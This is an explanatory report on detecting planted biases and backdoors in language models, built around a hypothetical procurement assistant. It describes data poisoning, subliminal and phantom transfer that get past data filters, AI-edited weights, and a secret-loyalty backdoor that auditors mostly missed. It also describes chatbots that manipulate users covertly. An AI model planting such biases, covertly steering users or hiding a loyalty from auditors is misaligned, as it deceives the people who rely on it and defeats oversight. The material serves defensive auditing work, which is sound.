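AI models can now edit another model's weights to insert a backdoor, a task that takes skill to do by hand. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), an AI model received a written description of the backdoor and a few hundred labelled reviews, then edited the weights of models that classify reviews as positive or negative. Across 18 attempts on three model families, the paper reports an average attack success rate of 99.21%, with almost no change in accuracy on ordinary reviews. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) sets a harder task, in which the editing model gets the weights and an instruction but no examples, and can't run the model it is changing.

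These targets are easy to spot, but *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) notes that earlier editing methods could also inject misinformation or bias, so the same approach could plausibly introduce a subtler change.

Data checks cannot help here because there is no data to check. An examiner can instead compare the suspect model with the original. Pogorelec reports that, according to Microsoft, legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanted neurons tend to show up as large changes in a few places. The comparison works only if the examiner has a trustworthy original, which is why Microsoft stresses provenance, a record of where a model came from and who has handled it since.

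The simplest comparison uses a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash. If the developer publishes the hash of its release, the city's IT department can compute the hash of its own copy in minutes and compare the two. A match shows that the city has the file the developer released, but not that the release was clean. The hashes can also differ without tampering, because many people download compressed or converted copies.

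The customer can't make this comparison for a model that runs on the supplier's servers. Someone at the supplier could replace the model with a biased version after it had passed its tests. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) says that frontier AI companies probably did not reliably prevent such swaps at the time, and argues that in that case a swap would be easier than poisoning the data.

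### The developer

Most of these experiments assume that the developer is honest and the attacker is an outsider. Yan and colleagues mention in a footnote that the developer could be the attacker. A developer who wanted to steer public opinion might prefer to train the bias into the model instead of writing it into a system prompt, since users can sometimes extract a prompt and reviewers can read the logs. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* also treats the developer as a possible adversary.

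A dishonest developer can use as many poisoned examples as it likes. It also runs the filters, chooses which records to keep and decides what an examiner sees. If V's owner controlled the assistant's developer, a clean data audit supplied by that developer would be very weak evidence.

Evidence from other people is harder to fake. Data vendors keep their own invoices and copies of what they delivered, and former staff may remember an unusual batch of data. If none of that is available, the examiner has to rely on testing the model.

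### Provenance records

A provenance record for training data should show where each batch came from, who or what wrote it, when it arrived and which training run used it. It should also include a hash of each batch, so that later changes to the contents can be detected. Forethought recommends keeping tamper-proof records of all training data and treating data created partway through training with extra caution, because somebody with access to the unfinished model could tailor that data to it.

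Provenance records can show that a batch has no known source, or that one contractor wrote every procurement example in which V won, but they can't show that an example is biased. If an examiner later finds that the model favours V, the records also help establish whether somebody planted the bias.

Their main weakness is that they can accurately name a source without showing that it is dishonest. The entry for the 25 Gibble examples would correctly name the vendor that supplied them. The vendor's list of contractors might identify the writer, but only if the examiner can obtain it.

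### Reading a sample

The obvious way to check a dataset is to read some of it. Suppose a pretraining corpus contains a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and an examiner reads 100,000 chosen at random. Each poisoned document has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in the sample. The chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − 100,000/1,000,000,000)^250 ≈ 2.5%

At one minute per document, that takes one person about a year. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the examiner would have to read about 12 million documents, which would take nearly 120 years.

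Fine-tuning sets are small enough to sample by hand. If 52 of Alpaca's 52,000 examples are poisoned, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, and takes about 50 hours to read. For the 25 Gibble examples among 10,000, a sample of about 1,100 gives the same chance.

All of these figures assume that the reader recognises a poisoned document on sight. That is reasonable for a page that turns into gibberish halfway through, but not for a short article about a city's successful purchase of desks. A reader who saw only one poisoned example about V would probably not suspect it.

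A search can help if the examiner already suspects somebody, because a corpus may contain only a few thousand pages that name V, and a person can read them all. Some of those pages may well be V's own advertising, which developers collect along with everything else. An unusual cluster of similar pages from new websites would therefore be a better reason for suspicion than praise alone.

### Perplexity filters

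Developers can't read a billion documents, so they use automatic filters. One common kind measures perplexity, or how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens, where p_i is the probability the model gave to the i-th token, it is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p_i)

A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Random tokens have very high perplexity, so a perplexity filter should flag the gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues used.

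Filtering out text that a language model predicts poorly fails to catch well-written bias. Chaudhari and colleagues measured an average perplexity, or unpredictability, of 7.8 for their poisoned answers and 14.1 for clean examples, so such a filter would have removed clean examples first. A language model wrote the poisoned answers, and another language model can usually predict such text easily. Removing the most predictable text instead wouldn't help much, because it would also remove much of the machine-written text that developers now deliberately include in training data.

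False alarms are a problem even for a filter that catches every poisoned document. If it also flags 1% of the clean documents in the billion, it flags about 10 million in total, of which one in 40,000 is poisoned. The developer can delete all 10 million, which protects the model but doesn't reveal that an attack took place.

### Review by another model

A developer can also ask a language model to judge each training example. Yan and colleagues tested this against the hidden instructions of 2023 by having ChatGPT rate the quality of each example and dropping those with low scores. This removed most of the poisoned examples in most tests, and the negative slant on Biden fell to about the level of a clean model. The method worked there because a needlessly negative answer doesn't fit the question very well. It was less successful with a positive slant on Biden and with either slant on abortion.

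Telling the finished model to avoid bias was much less effective. The team added this instruction to every request, and it had almost no effect on the slanted opinions.

To get its poisoned answers past this sort of review, Chaudhari's group revised them until an automatic scorer found little bias. A separate model then rated the examples for bias from 1 to 10, and the scores for poisoned and clean examples looked the same. Detectors for toxic or hurtful language did no better. One of them classed more of the clean answers as negative (61.4%) than of the poisoned ones (32.9%).

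Chaudhari and colleagues suggest giving the reviewer specific rules for each task. A rule that a review summary may not recommend another product would catch the Gibble examples without anyone having to guess the shop's name. Such rules are sensible, but they can't detect the bias in the purchasing case, because an assistant that compares bids is supposed to name a company. The examiner would have to count how often each supplier wins across all the procurement examples in which the bids are equally good.

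### Traits in harmless-looking data

Subliminal learning suggests that a model can pick up a bias from data with no poison in the text. Every check so far assumes that the poison is there, even if it's hard to recognise. Cloud and colleagues, who first reported the effect in 2025, told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those sequences then named owls as its favourite animal more often, although the data never mentioned them. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the general finding, though its results differ somewhat in size.

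A backdoor can pass from one model to another the same way a love of owls can. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French when the prompt contained a female name. They then trained student models on number sequences from that teacher, so a reviewer could read every row of the training set without finding a name or any French. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name, and never on prompts with a male name or no name.

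The students in this result learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, which contain more information than the text. Training on the text alone took 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000, and the rate peaked at 17.0%. Dubiński and colleagues present this as proof that the transfer is possible, and say they haven't established how much it matters in commercial training.

Researchers disagree about when subliminal learning occurs. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which would make it easy to avoid. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found exceptions to both claims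 in small models, where a preference passed through number sequences even with full fine-tuning, and sometimes between models with different starting weights, training data or architecture.

Transfer between different models was usually weak, though. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students ended up with a stronger preference than any control, typically by about 35 percentage points. When the two differed in starting weights and in the order of their pretraining data, only 19% did, and the typical gain among those was under one point. Using a teacher from another family therefore lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

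Tang and colleagues also found a pattern that a data check might detect. When they replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers but kept how often each number appeared, 40–92% of the effect remained in one model family and only 5–36% in another. In the first family, much of the signal was therefore in the number frequencies, which someone could measure by comparing the dataset with one from a clean teacher.

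### A poison that survives filtering

Few companies train assistants on lists of numbers. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with ordinary questions and answers, and it worked across model families. They told a teacher model to feel warmly about a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer briefly. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or that a reviewing model rated as at all favourable to it. The remaining examples, such as one converting 15 degrees Celsius to 59 Fahrenheit, looked like a dataset for teaching conciseness.

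Student models trained on this data still named the target when the researchers asked for their favourite leader, country and so on. The researchers then applied eleven data-level defences, including a control that deleted a random tenth of the examples. In one defence, the reviewing model was given the target, an explanation of the attack and the name of the model that had written the data. The table gives the share of questions on which GPT-4.1 named the target after training on the remaining data. For models trained on clean data, the share stayed near zero.

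| Target | Random deletion | Review by an informed model | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The informed reviewer flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples, and none of the filters based on word counts or reviewing models caught more than 6%. They flagged clean data about as often. The filters can work, since the same methods found every poisoned example in several older kinds of attack.

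Paraphrasing worked better than Draganov and colleagues suggest when they call the reductions marginal. It cut mentions of Stalin by three quarters in GPT-4.1 and mentions of Reagan from 78% to 24% in the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini. But mentions of the United Kingdom went up in the smaller model, so paraphrasing is of little use to somebody who doesn't know the target. The team didn't formally test whether human readers would do better.

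In another version, which used a trigger, models trained on a half-poisoned dataset favoured Catholicism more when the prompt mentioned Reagan. This is similar in structure to an assistant that favours V only when the buyer is a public body.

The attack's strength depended on the share of poisoned examples, not the number, which helps the defender. Poisoning 2,000 examples in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 in a set of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite. One plausible reason for the difference is that clean examples counteract a faint slant in each answer but not a gibberish trigger. A single contractor with 25 examples probably couldn't carry out this attack, but someone who supplied half the dataset, or the model that wrote it, could.

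Someone reading a random sample would therefore come across poisoned examples immediately but have no way to recognise them. Knowing who supplied the data or which teacher model generated it is more informative than reading the text, and an examiner can test a teacher model directly. Researchers are also trying to recover the hidden trait from the data itself. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Hu and colleagues did this for subliminal learning by automatically searching for a prompt that describes what the dataset teaches.

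## Whether users notice a biased answer, and how far it moves them

Data checks can miss a planted bias, but the officers who read the purchasing assistant's answers might still notice it or ignore the advice, and either would limit the damage. To measure this protection, an examiner has to estimate three quantities. Noticing is the share of users who say the answers are biased, minus the share who would say so about a clean model. The effect is the difference in what users believe or choose when they use the biased model instead of an unbiased one. The benefit of a warning is how much that difference shrinks when users are warned that the answers may be biased.

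None of these can substitute for another. An officer may suspect that the assistant favours V and still buy from V because it delivers sooner, while a colleague may notice nothing and buy from W out of habit. The effect also matters legally, since one test in European Union law is whether a practice materially distorts behaviour.

### Opinions and budgets

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote unaided. The others had a writing assistant that suggested sentences, and the researchers had slanted it either for or against social media. Afterwards, 45% of the people with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. Each version moved opinions by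 about 0.2 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small effect. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.)

Only 10% of participants noticed the imbalance when the assistant agreed with them, and 30% when it didn't. A lack of complaints therefore shouldn't reassure an office, especially if its staff already like V.

Some of the same researchers later ran a similar experiment with more than 2,500 people, on topics such as the death penalty. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who saw the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale. That group included people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three quarters of the participants who had an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

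Chatbots can shift decisions too. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to divide a city's money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Each participant proposed a split, discussed it with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot, and then revised it. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 more. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 more. All four changes differed significantly from those in the neutral group.

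When asked directly, 54% of the people with a biased chatbot said it was biased, but the researchers found no significant evidence that these people resisted the bias better. That result is weak because fewer than 200 people had a biased chatbot and noticing wasn't randomly assigned. The 54% also overstates noticing as defined above, since it doesn't subtract the share of people who thought the neutral chatbot was biased.

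The biased chatbots stressed different considerations, such as citizens' safety or a fairer society, but their persuasion techniques didn't differ significantly from the neutral one's. The purchasing assistant is similarly selective when it mentions V's early delivery and leaves out W's longer warranty.

The way researchers ask about bias affects how many people report it. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical dilemmas and an AI adviser, which in some groups had a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option. In the financial dilemmas, about 60% of decisions shifted to a harmful option with the manipulative advisers, compared with 28% or 36% with a neutral one (the paper gives both figures). The researchers never asked about hidden motives, and only 13% and 29% of participants in the two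 manipulated groups brought them up. Some of the others may have been suspicious without saying so.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of open persuasion in much larger trials, in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about a political issue. The models argued for an assigned side and moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The paper estimates that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move them by 15.9 points. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of the models' factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average, so someone who planted a backdoor to get a large effect might leave errors that users could check.

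These are changes in opinion, which don't always lead to changes in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both and found sizable effects on political behaviour too, but an examiner still shouldn't use shifts on an opinion scale to calculate effects on purchases.

### Product recommendations

The experiment most similar to the purchasing office case is reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In it, 2,012 regular e-book readers each picked a book from a large catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

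| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

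For each participant, detection accuracy is the share of the products they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who reported no bias score zero. A separate measure, the share of participants who reported any bias, was 22.3% with the ordinary promoting chatbot and 14.6% with the covert one.

Some people also reported bias when the chatbot was neutral. Their average accuracy was 37.6%, and the average over everyone who used the neutral chatbot was 3.6%, which implies that about 10% reported bias. Covert promotion raised that share to 14.6%, an increase of only about 5 percentage points, while it raised choices of sponsored books by about 14 points.

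The covert chatbot still wrote an average of 29 more words about sponsored books than about other books, and it added more caveats to the other books. Across the three promoting chatbots, caveats about rival books were the best predictor that someone would choose a sponsored one. This is only a correlation, because the study did not control when the models used caveats. It suggests that an officer who checks what the assistant says about V should also check how it describes W.

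### Whether warnings help

A warning can reduce how much AI political persuasion changes people's opinions. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants first read that AI models can be prompted to persuade and may emphasise one side, and this warning cut the change in their opinions by about 48%. Also telling people which way the model would argue did not significantly reduce the change further.

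Product labels have worked less well. In the book experiment, the warning and labels lowered choices of sponsored books by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The standard errors are consistent with a true drop of about 12 points, but not 17, which would have reversed half the increase that promotion produced over the neutral chatbot. Many people may also overlook a label. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), which tested adverts inside chatbot answers, 29 of 60 participants neither noticed nor clicked the disclosure.

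The wording of a warning could explain part of the difference. Science News reports that a disclaimer similar to "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't protect people from the biased writing assistant. An officer who followed a disclaimer like that would check V's delivery date and find it correct. Another possible reason is that people in the political experiments usually had an opinion to defend, whereas someone browsing for a book may not. An officer with two equally good bids is more like the person browsing for a book, so an examiner shouldn't assume that a warning would halve the effect at the purchasing office.

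Warnings can also make people resist good advice. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT argue truthfully for the consensus among economists with 2,144 Americans who disagreed with it. When people were warned that ChatGPT was biased against their party, its persuasive effect fell by 28% and they argued back more.

A more selective precaution is for officers to rank the bids before consulting the assistant. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the writing experiments, told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. Writing down the initial rankings would also let an office track how often the assistant changed an officer's mind, and which bidders benefited.

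### Prompted models and backdoored models

Nearly all of these experiments used ordinary models that researchers had biased with a prompt, not backdoored ones. Jakesch and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned models didn't consistently produce the intended opinion.

In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), Oh, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a code-writing model to suggest insecure code whenever a request contained a trigger such as "sql query", which programmers would naturally type. Thirty professional developers then completed three tasks. Ten used a tool that wrote code on request, ten used an autocomplete tool and ten had no tool. Of the ten who could request code, seven to nine used the insecure suggestion, depending on the flaw. Four of those ten worked in cybersecurity, and all four used an insecure suggestion at least once.

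Using a poisoned suggestion doesn't always make the result worse. In the database task, nine of the ten developers in each group produced vulnerable code, because developers made the same mistake without the code-writing tool. In the task that involved running a system command, seven of the ten with the tool produced vulnerable code, compared with two of the ten without it. The experiment had no group with a clean version of the tool, so some of the harm may come from relying on any assistant.

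Users see only the text, so the same answer should affect them equally whether a prompt or a backdoor produced it. But the effect sizes from the prompted experiments don't apply to the purchasing assistant, because most of the models tested were far more biased. When Jakesch and colleagues checked their writing assistant, 86% of its full-sentence suggestions took the assigned side. The purchasing assistant's eight-point lean should be much harder to notice and should change fewer decisions.

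Training could also make a model more persuasive than a prompt does. Hackenburg and colleagues raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9 by having a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. Fine-tuning on successful conversations, which is closer to how someone would plant a backdoor, added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. Poisoning can make a bias easier to notice if it also lowers the quality of the answers, as it did for questions about Joe Biden in experiments by Yan and colleagues.

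### Reasons to expect small effects

The best evidence for small effects comes from an eight-week study of ordinary chatbot use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. One group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 in another group that had a single openly persuasive conversation. These effects correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month.

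The chatbot's hidden arguments were about basic income, but it mentioned the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. Users still noticed something, since they rated the chatbot 0.12 standard deviations more biased than the control group did and were less willing to recommend it.

Openings wouldn't be scarce in the purchasing office, where officers ask for a recommendation and every comparison for a public buyer carries the bias. If an officer has no view about V, the assistant also has no existing opinion to overcome. But scarce openings don't fully explain the small effect. The estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations, and people whose earlier conversations had offered more openings were no more persuaded. A brief mention seems to be much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

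Slight biases may have no measurable effect, but studies disagree. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that discussing a policy with a steered model moved voters 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position, but detected no effect when the same models were not steered. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) found that voters in the 2024 American election moved towards Biden after five exchanges with one of three models that favoured him without being steered. The disagreement matters for backdoored models because a small planted bias is probably more like a model's own lean than like an instruction to persuade.

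Persuasion also fades. In the GPT-4o conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues followed up, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. This fading offers less protection when an officer places an order the same afternoon they read a biased answer.

Competing sources of information offer more protection. The developers with the autocomplete tool mostly searched the web before writing anything, and for each flaw, only three or four of the ten used the poisoned suggestion. Salvi and colleagues removed this protection by asking their participants not to look the books up. A purchasing officer can call references and ask colleagues, but V's rivals can correct a misleading impression only if the officer gives them the chance.

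### From recommendations to purchases

A bias that changes few decisions in any one office can still matter across all of them. If officers in many cities together used the assistant for 10,000 comparisons a year, the bias of eight percentage points would change about 800 recommendations (10,000 × 0.08).

The number of changed purchases will almost certainly be lower. Let b_V be the probability that an officer buys from V after the assistant names V, and b_W the probability that the officer buys from V even though the assistant names W. Then:

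changed purchases = 800 × (b_V − b_W)

The difference in brackets is at most 1, so 800 is an upper bound. The difference would be 1 only if officers always followed the assistant. Some would have bought from V anyway, others will choose W whatever the assistant recommends, and a committee may overrule an officer or cancel the order.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad and then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they switched about 33% of the time. If officers ranked the bids first and then switched at that rate, the difference in brackets would be 0.33, and about 260 purchases would change. This is a rough estimate because judging faces is very different from buying desks, so an examiner should use the office's own records instead if it keeps any.

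In the book experiment, promotion changed which book participants picked but had no significant effect on whether they kept it or took a dollar instead. Across the groups, only 30% to 39% kept their book.

The bound of 800 assumes that the bias affects only which company the assistant names. If the bias also makes the praise of V more convincing, V could gain purchases even where a clean model would have recommended V too. An officer who has read several times that V is reliable might also start ordering from V without asking the assistant.

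If each office made twelve comparisons a year, the 10,000 comparisons would come from about 830 offices. Each office would receive roughly one extra recommendation of V, so the bias would be visible only in their pooled records.

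## Testing a model through its answers

Pooled records from 830 offices would show how often the assistant named V, but not how often an unbiased assistant would have named V for the same bids. An examiner who can run the model can measure the difference by asking it controlled questions. This kind of behavioural test uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it also works on a model that runs on a supplier's servers. The procedure has five steps:

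1. List the principals who might benefit from a bias and the conditions that might trigger it.
2. Write matched prompts that are identical except for a name or one fact about the user.
3. Put each prompt to the model many times, with the settings its users have.
4. Give the answers to a scorer who doesn't know which version of the prompt produced them.
5. Put the same prompts to a reference model and compare the results.

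### Writing matched prompts

At the purchasing office, the possible principals are the companies that bid for contracts, along with their owners and large investors. The possible triggers are facts that officers' requests reveal, such as the type of buyer, the product, the size of the contract and the language. The office's past requests are a good source for both lists, because a trigger that never occurs in them has never affected the office.

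The examiner then takes a pair of real bids and writes eight versions of the request, one for each combination of three choices: whether V's name is on the bid with early delivery or the one with the longer warranty, whether V is listed first or second, and whether the buyer is public or private. Across these versions, each company's name appears equally often on each bid and in each position. A model that ignores names will therefore choose V half the time, even if one bid is clearly better. Comparing the answers for public and private buyers shows whether a preference for V's name depends on the type of buyer.

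A prompt can signal a public body through a letterhead, an email address or a mention of procurement rules, and the examiner should try several of these. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a test with 14.8 million prompts in which Tonneau and colleagues signalled the same social group in different ways. The signals had only partly overlapping effects on the models' answers, and even the direction of the apparent bias could depend on which signal was used.

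A model may be able to tell it is being tested when the prompts are too neatly matched. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models, using job applications, loan files and emergency cases that differed only in a person's name. When the models had to rank four copies of one application under different names, they declared a tie every time. They also declared ties when the copies differed only in a detail such as a hobby, so the ties don't show whether the models have racial preferences. When asked what these requests were for, the models called them fairness or bias tests 89% of the time.

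The ties disappeared when the applications also differed in quality and the researchers rotated the names so that each group appeared equally often at each quality level. After these changes, only 2% of the models' descriptions mentioned a fairness test. An examiner at the purchasing office should likewise use bids that differ in realistic ways and rotate the names across them.

Two other findings from the study concern errors by the auditor. Being listed first raised a candidate's rank by about 0.11 positions, an effect at least comparable to any demographic effect the study measured. In another part of the study, rewording the instructions seemed to lower Black applicants' scores by 0.32 points, but the groups had received different applications. Once the analysis accounted for that difference, the effect was 0.01 points.

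### Scoring and the reference model

If the assistant has to end its answer with a company's name, a program can count the names. For longer answers, a person or a second model has to judge how strongly each one favours V. The examiner should first replace the companies' names with neutral labels and shuffle the answers, because the judge may be biased for or against V.

Language models used as judges also make mistakes. Lamerton and Roger used one to decide whether their test models had shown the planted loyalty to a politician, and checked 50 of its verdicts by hand. Five were wrong, all of them false reports of loyalty. In a separate set of audits, the judge was right about only 71 of the 106 answers it flagged.

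The reference model is necessary because clean models also prefer some companies to others. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, used names as controlled probes in a test with 1.9 billion data points. The models favoured Western companies and penalised defence and pharmaceutical firms. If V is Western and W isn't, a name swap could reveal a preference that nobody planted. A clean model might even favour V only for public buyers, if its training data describes V as an experienced government contractor.

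The closest reference for a fine-tuned model is the same model before fine-tuning, because it should have most of the same ordinary preferences. It doesn't help if the planted bias was already present before fine-tuning. A model from another developer is less likely to share the bias but will differ from the suspect in many harmless ways, so it makes sense to use both. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the defender has no trusted reference model and treats this as the realistic case. The examiner can then still make the public–private comparison, but can't tell how much of the gap a clean model would have shown.

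### How many answers are enough

Suppose the examiner wants to distinguish a model that names V 58% of the time from one that does so 50% of the time. The usual approximation for the number of answers needed in each arm (each set of answers being compared) is:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.58 and p₂ is 0.50. The term z_α is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference. The term z_β is 0.84 for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. The test needs about 605 answers per arm, or 1,210 in total. With 100 answers per arm, the chance of detecting the gap would be only about 21%.

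| Test for an eight-point lean, with 80% power | Answers per arm |
|---|---|
| One planned comparison | 605 |
| The same, if the scorer misreads 10% of answers at random | 950 |
| The gap between public and private buyers, compared with the same gap in a reference model (four arms) | 1,220 |
| Each of 200 candidate triggers | 1,560 |
| Trigger present in one prompt in ten, not isolated | 61,000 |
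| Trigger present in one prompt in a thousand, not isolated | 600 million |

The figure for 200 candidates is higher because each additional test is another chance of a false alarm. At the 5% level, 200 harmless candidates would produce about ten false alarms. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 200, which raises z_α to 3.66 and the requirement to about 1,560 answers per arm. With one shared control arm, the whole search takes about 314,000 answers. Screening all 200 with 605 answers each and retesting the suspicious ones on fresh prompts takes less than half as many, but if each round has 80% power, a candidate with a real effect has only about a 64% chance of passing both.

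The last two rows show what happens if the examiner doesn't separate the triggered prompts from the rest. If only one prompt in a thousand contains the trigger, the share of all answers naming V rises from 50% to 50.008%. The number of answers required is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so detecting a gap a thousand times smaller takes about a million times as many answers. At ten answers a second, collecting both arms would take almost four years.

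The 605 answers should also come from many different pairs of bids. Asking about one pair 605 times would measure the model's preference in that case precisely but reveal little about other cases. Vohra and Ravikiran list this as a limitation of their work, which had only 12 basic profiles in each field.

An examiner can sometimes use fewer answers. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the rate of the single-token choice in the purchasing example from 58% to about 66%, so about 150 answers per arm are enough. It also magnifies harmless preferences, so the reference model must run at the same temperature. If the software reports token probabilities and the answer is a single token, the examiner can read the probability of V directly, without repeating any prompt.

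The whole procedure is worth testing with an artificial bias of the expected size. Vohra and Ravikiran inserted artificial disparities into their rankings. They recovered 0.48 of a position when they had inserted 0.50, but couldn't reliably distinguish 0.10 from zero. At the purchasing office, the examiner could change enough of a clean model's answers from W to V to create an eight-point lean, then check whether the analysis detects it. The section "Judging a result: false alarms, missed cases and accidental bias" covers how to interpret a test that finds nothing.

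### Searching through possible triggers

With enough computing power, an examiner can try far more than 200 candidates. Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models, along with clean versions trained on the same data without the poison. They added each of about 24,000 strings to about 150 prompts and ranked the strings by how often they produced the target behaviour. This search recovered the planted trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but more sophisticated methods that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never did.

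The test made the search easier because the planted trigger was always among the candidates and the researchers knew which behaviour to look for. The behaviours were also strong, and weaker ones would be harder to distinguish from chance. With only 150 answers per candidate, more than 500 of 24,000 harmless strings would by chance look as suspicious as one that caused an eight-point lean. Some of the backdoors had no special string. Instead, the model wrote negatively about a famous person whenever that person came up, so the examiner had to vary the subject of the prompt.

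### A loyalty that auditors could not find

Lamerton and Roger tested how much an auditor's prior knowledge matters. They fine-tuned three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5-Instruct (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters) on 60,237 invented conversations. In some, the model encouraged an extremist user whose actions would help a particular politician. In the others, it refused because the user wasn't an extremist or supported somebody else.

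The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations that involved the relevant politician and met the activating condition, regardless of model size. It appeared in at most 2.5% of those that involved the politician but did not meet the activating condition. On ordinary chat, the backdoored models' token probabilities were almost the same as the original models', so comparing them on everyday prompts would have revealed very little.

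Much of this precision came from the examples of refusal. A fourth model, trained without them, also activated in 39% of conversations with extremists who opposed the politician and in 19% of those with supporters of other politicians, mostly ones with similar politics. The second figure may be about 13%, because the judge overcounted. A carelessly planted preference for V might similarly spread to companies that resemble V, which would make it easier to find.

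Lamerton and Roger then audited the models at five levels of auditor knowledge. They used five "static" techniques, meaning that the prompts were written in advance. They asked the model directly about its loyalty, started its answer with words that invited a confession, and did the same in a fake private notepad. They also had it continue raw text outside the chat format, or write both sides of a conversation. Each technique produced 30 answers per model at each level. The table gives the highest detection rate any technique achieved on any model.

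| Level | What the auditor knows | Best static result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the condition that activates this one | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the principal | 17% |
| 5 | The condition and the principal | 33% |

The 17% is five of 30 answers from directly questioning the 7-billion-weight model. Across all five techniques, only 3% to 6% of the three main models' answers at that level exposed the model. The zeros are also uncertain because the samples are small: no detections in 30 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. In Lamerton and Roger's earlier write-up, which used ten answers per technique, direct questioning never worked, even when the auditor knew the principal.

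Most of these techniques try to get the model to disclose information about itself, but the purchasing assistant may have only slightly altered scores for the token "V" and no such information to disclose. A matched-prompt test doesn't depend on disclosure. Lamerton and Roger used one to check whether the model had acquired the loyalty. About ten conversations in each arm would make the difference between 70% and 1% obvious. The auditors failed because they didn't know which conversations to test.

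### Automated auditors

A program can hold many more conversations with a model than a person can. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, uses one language model to audit another. The auditing model follows written instructions about what to look for and plays the user over several turns. A judge then scores the transcript for worrying behaviour.

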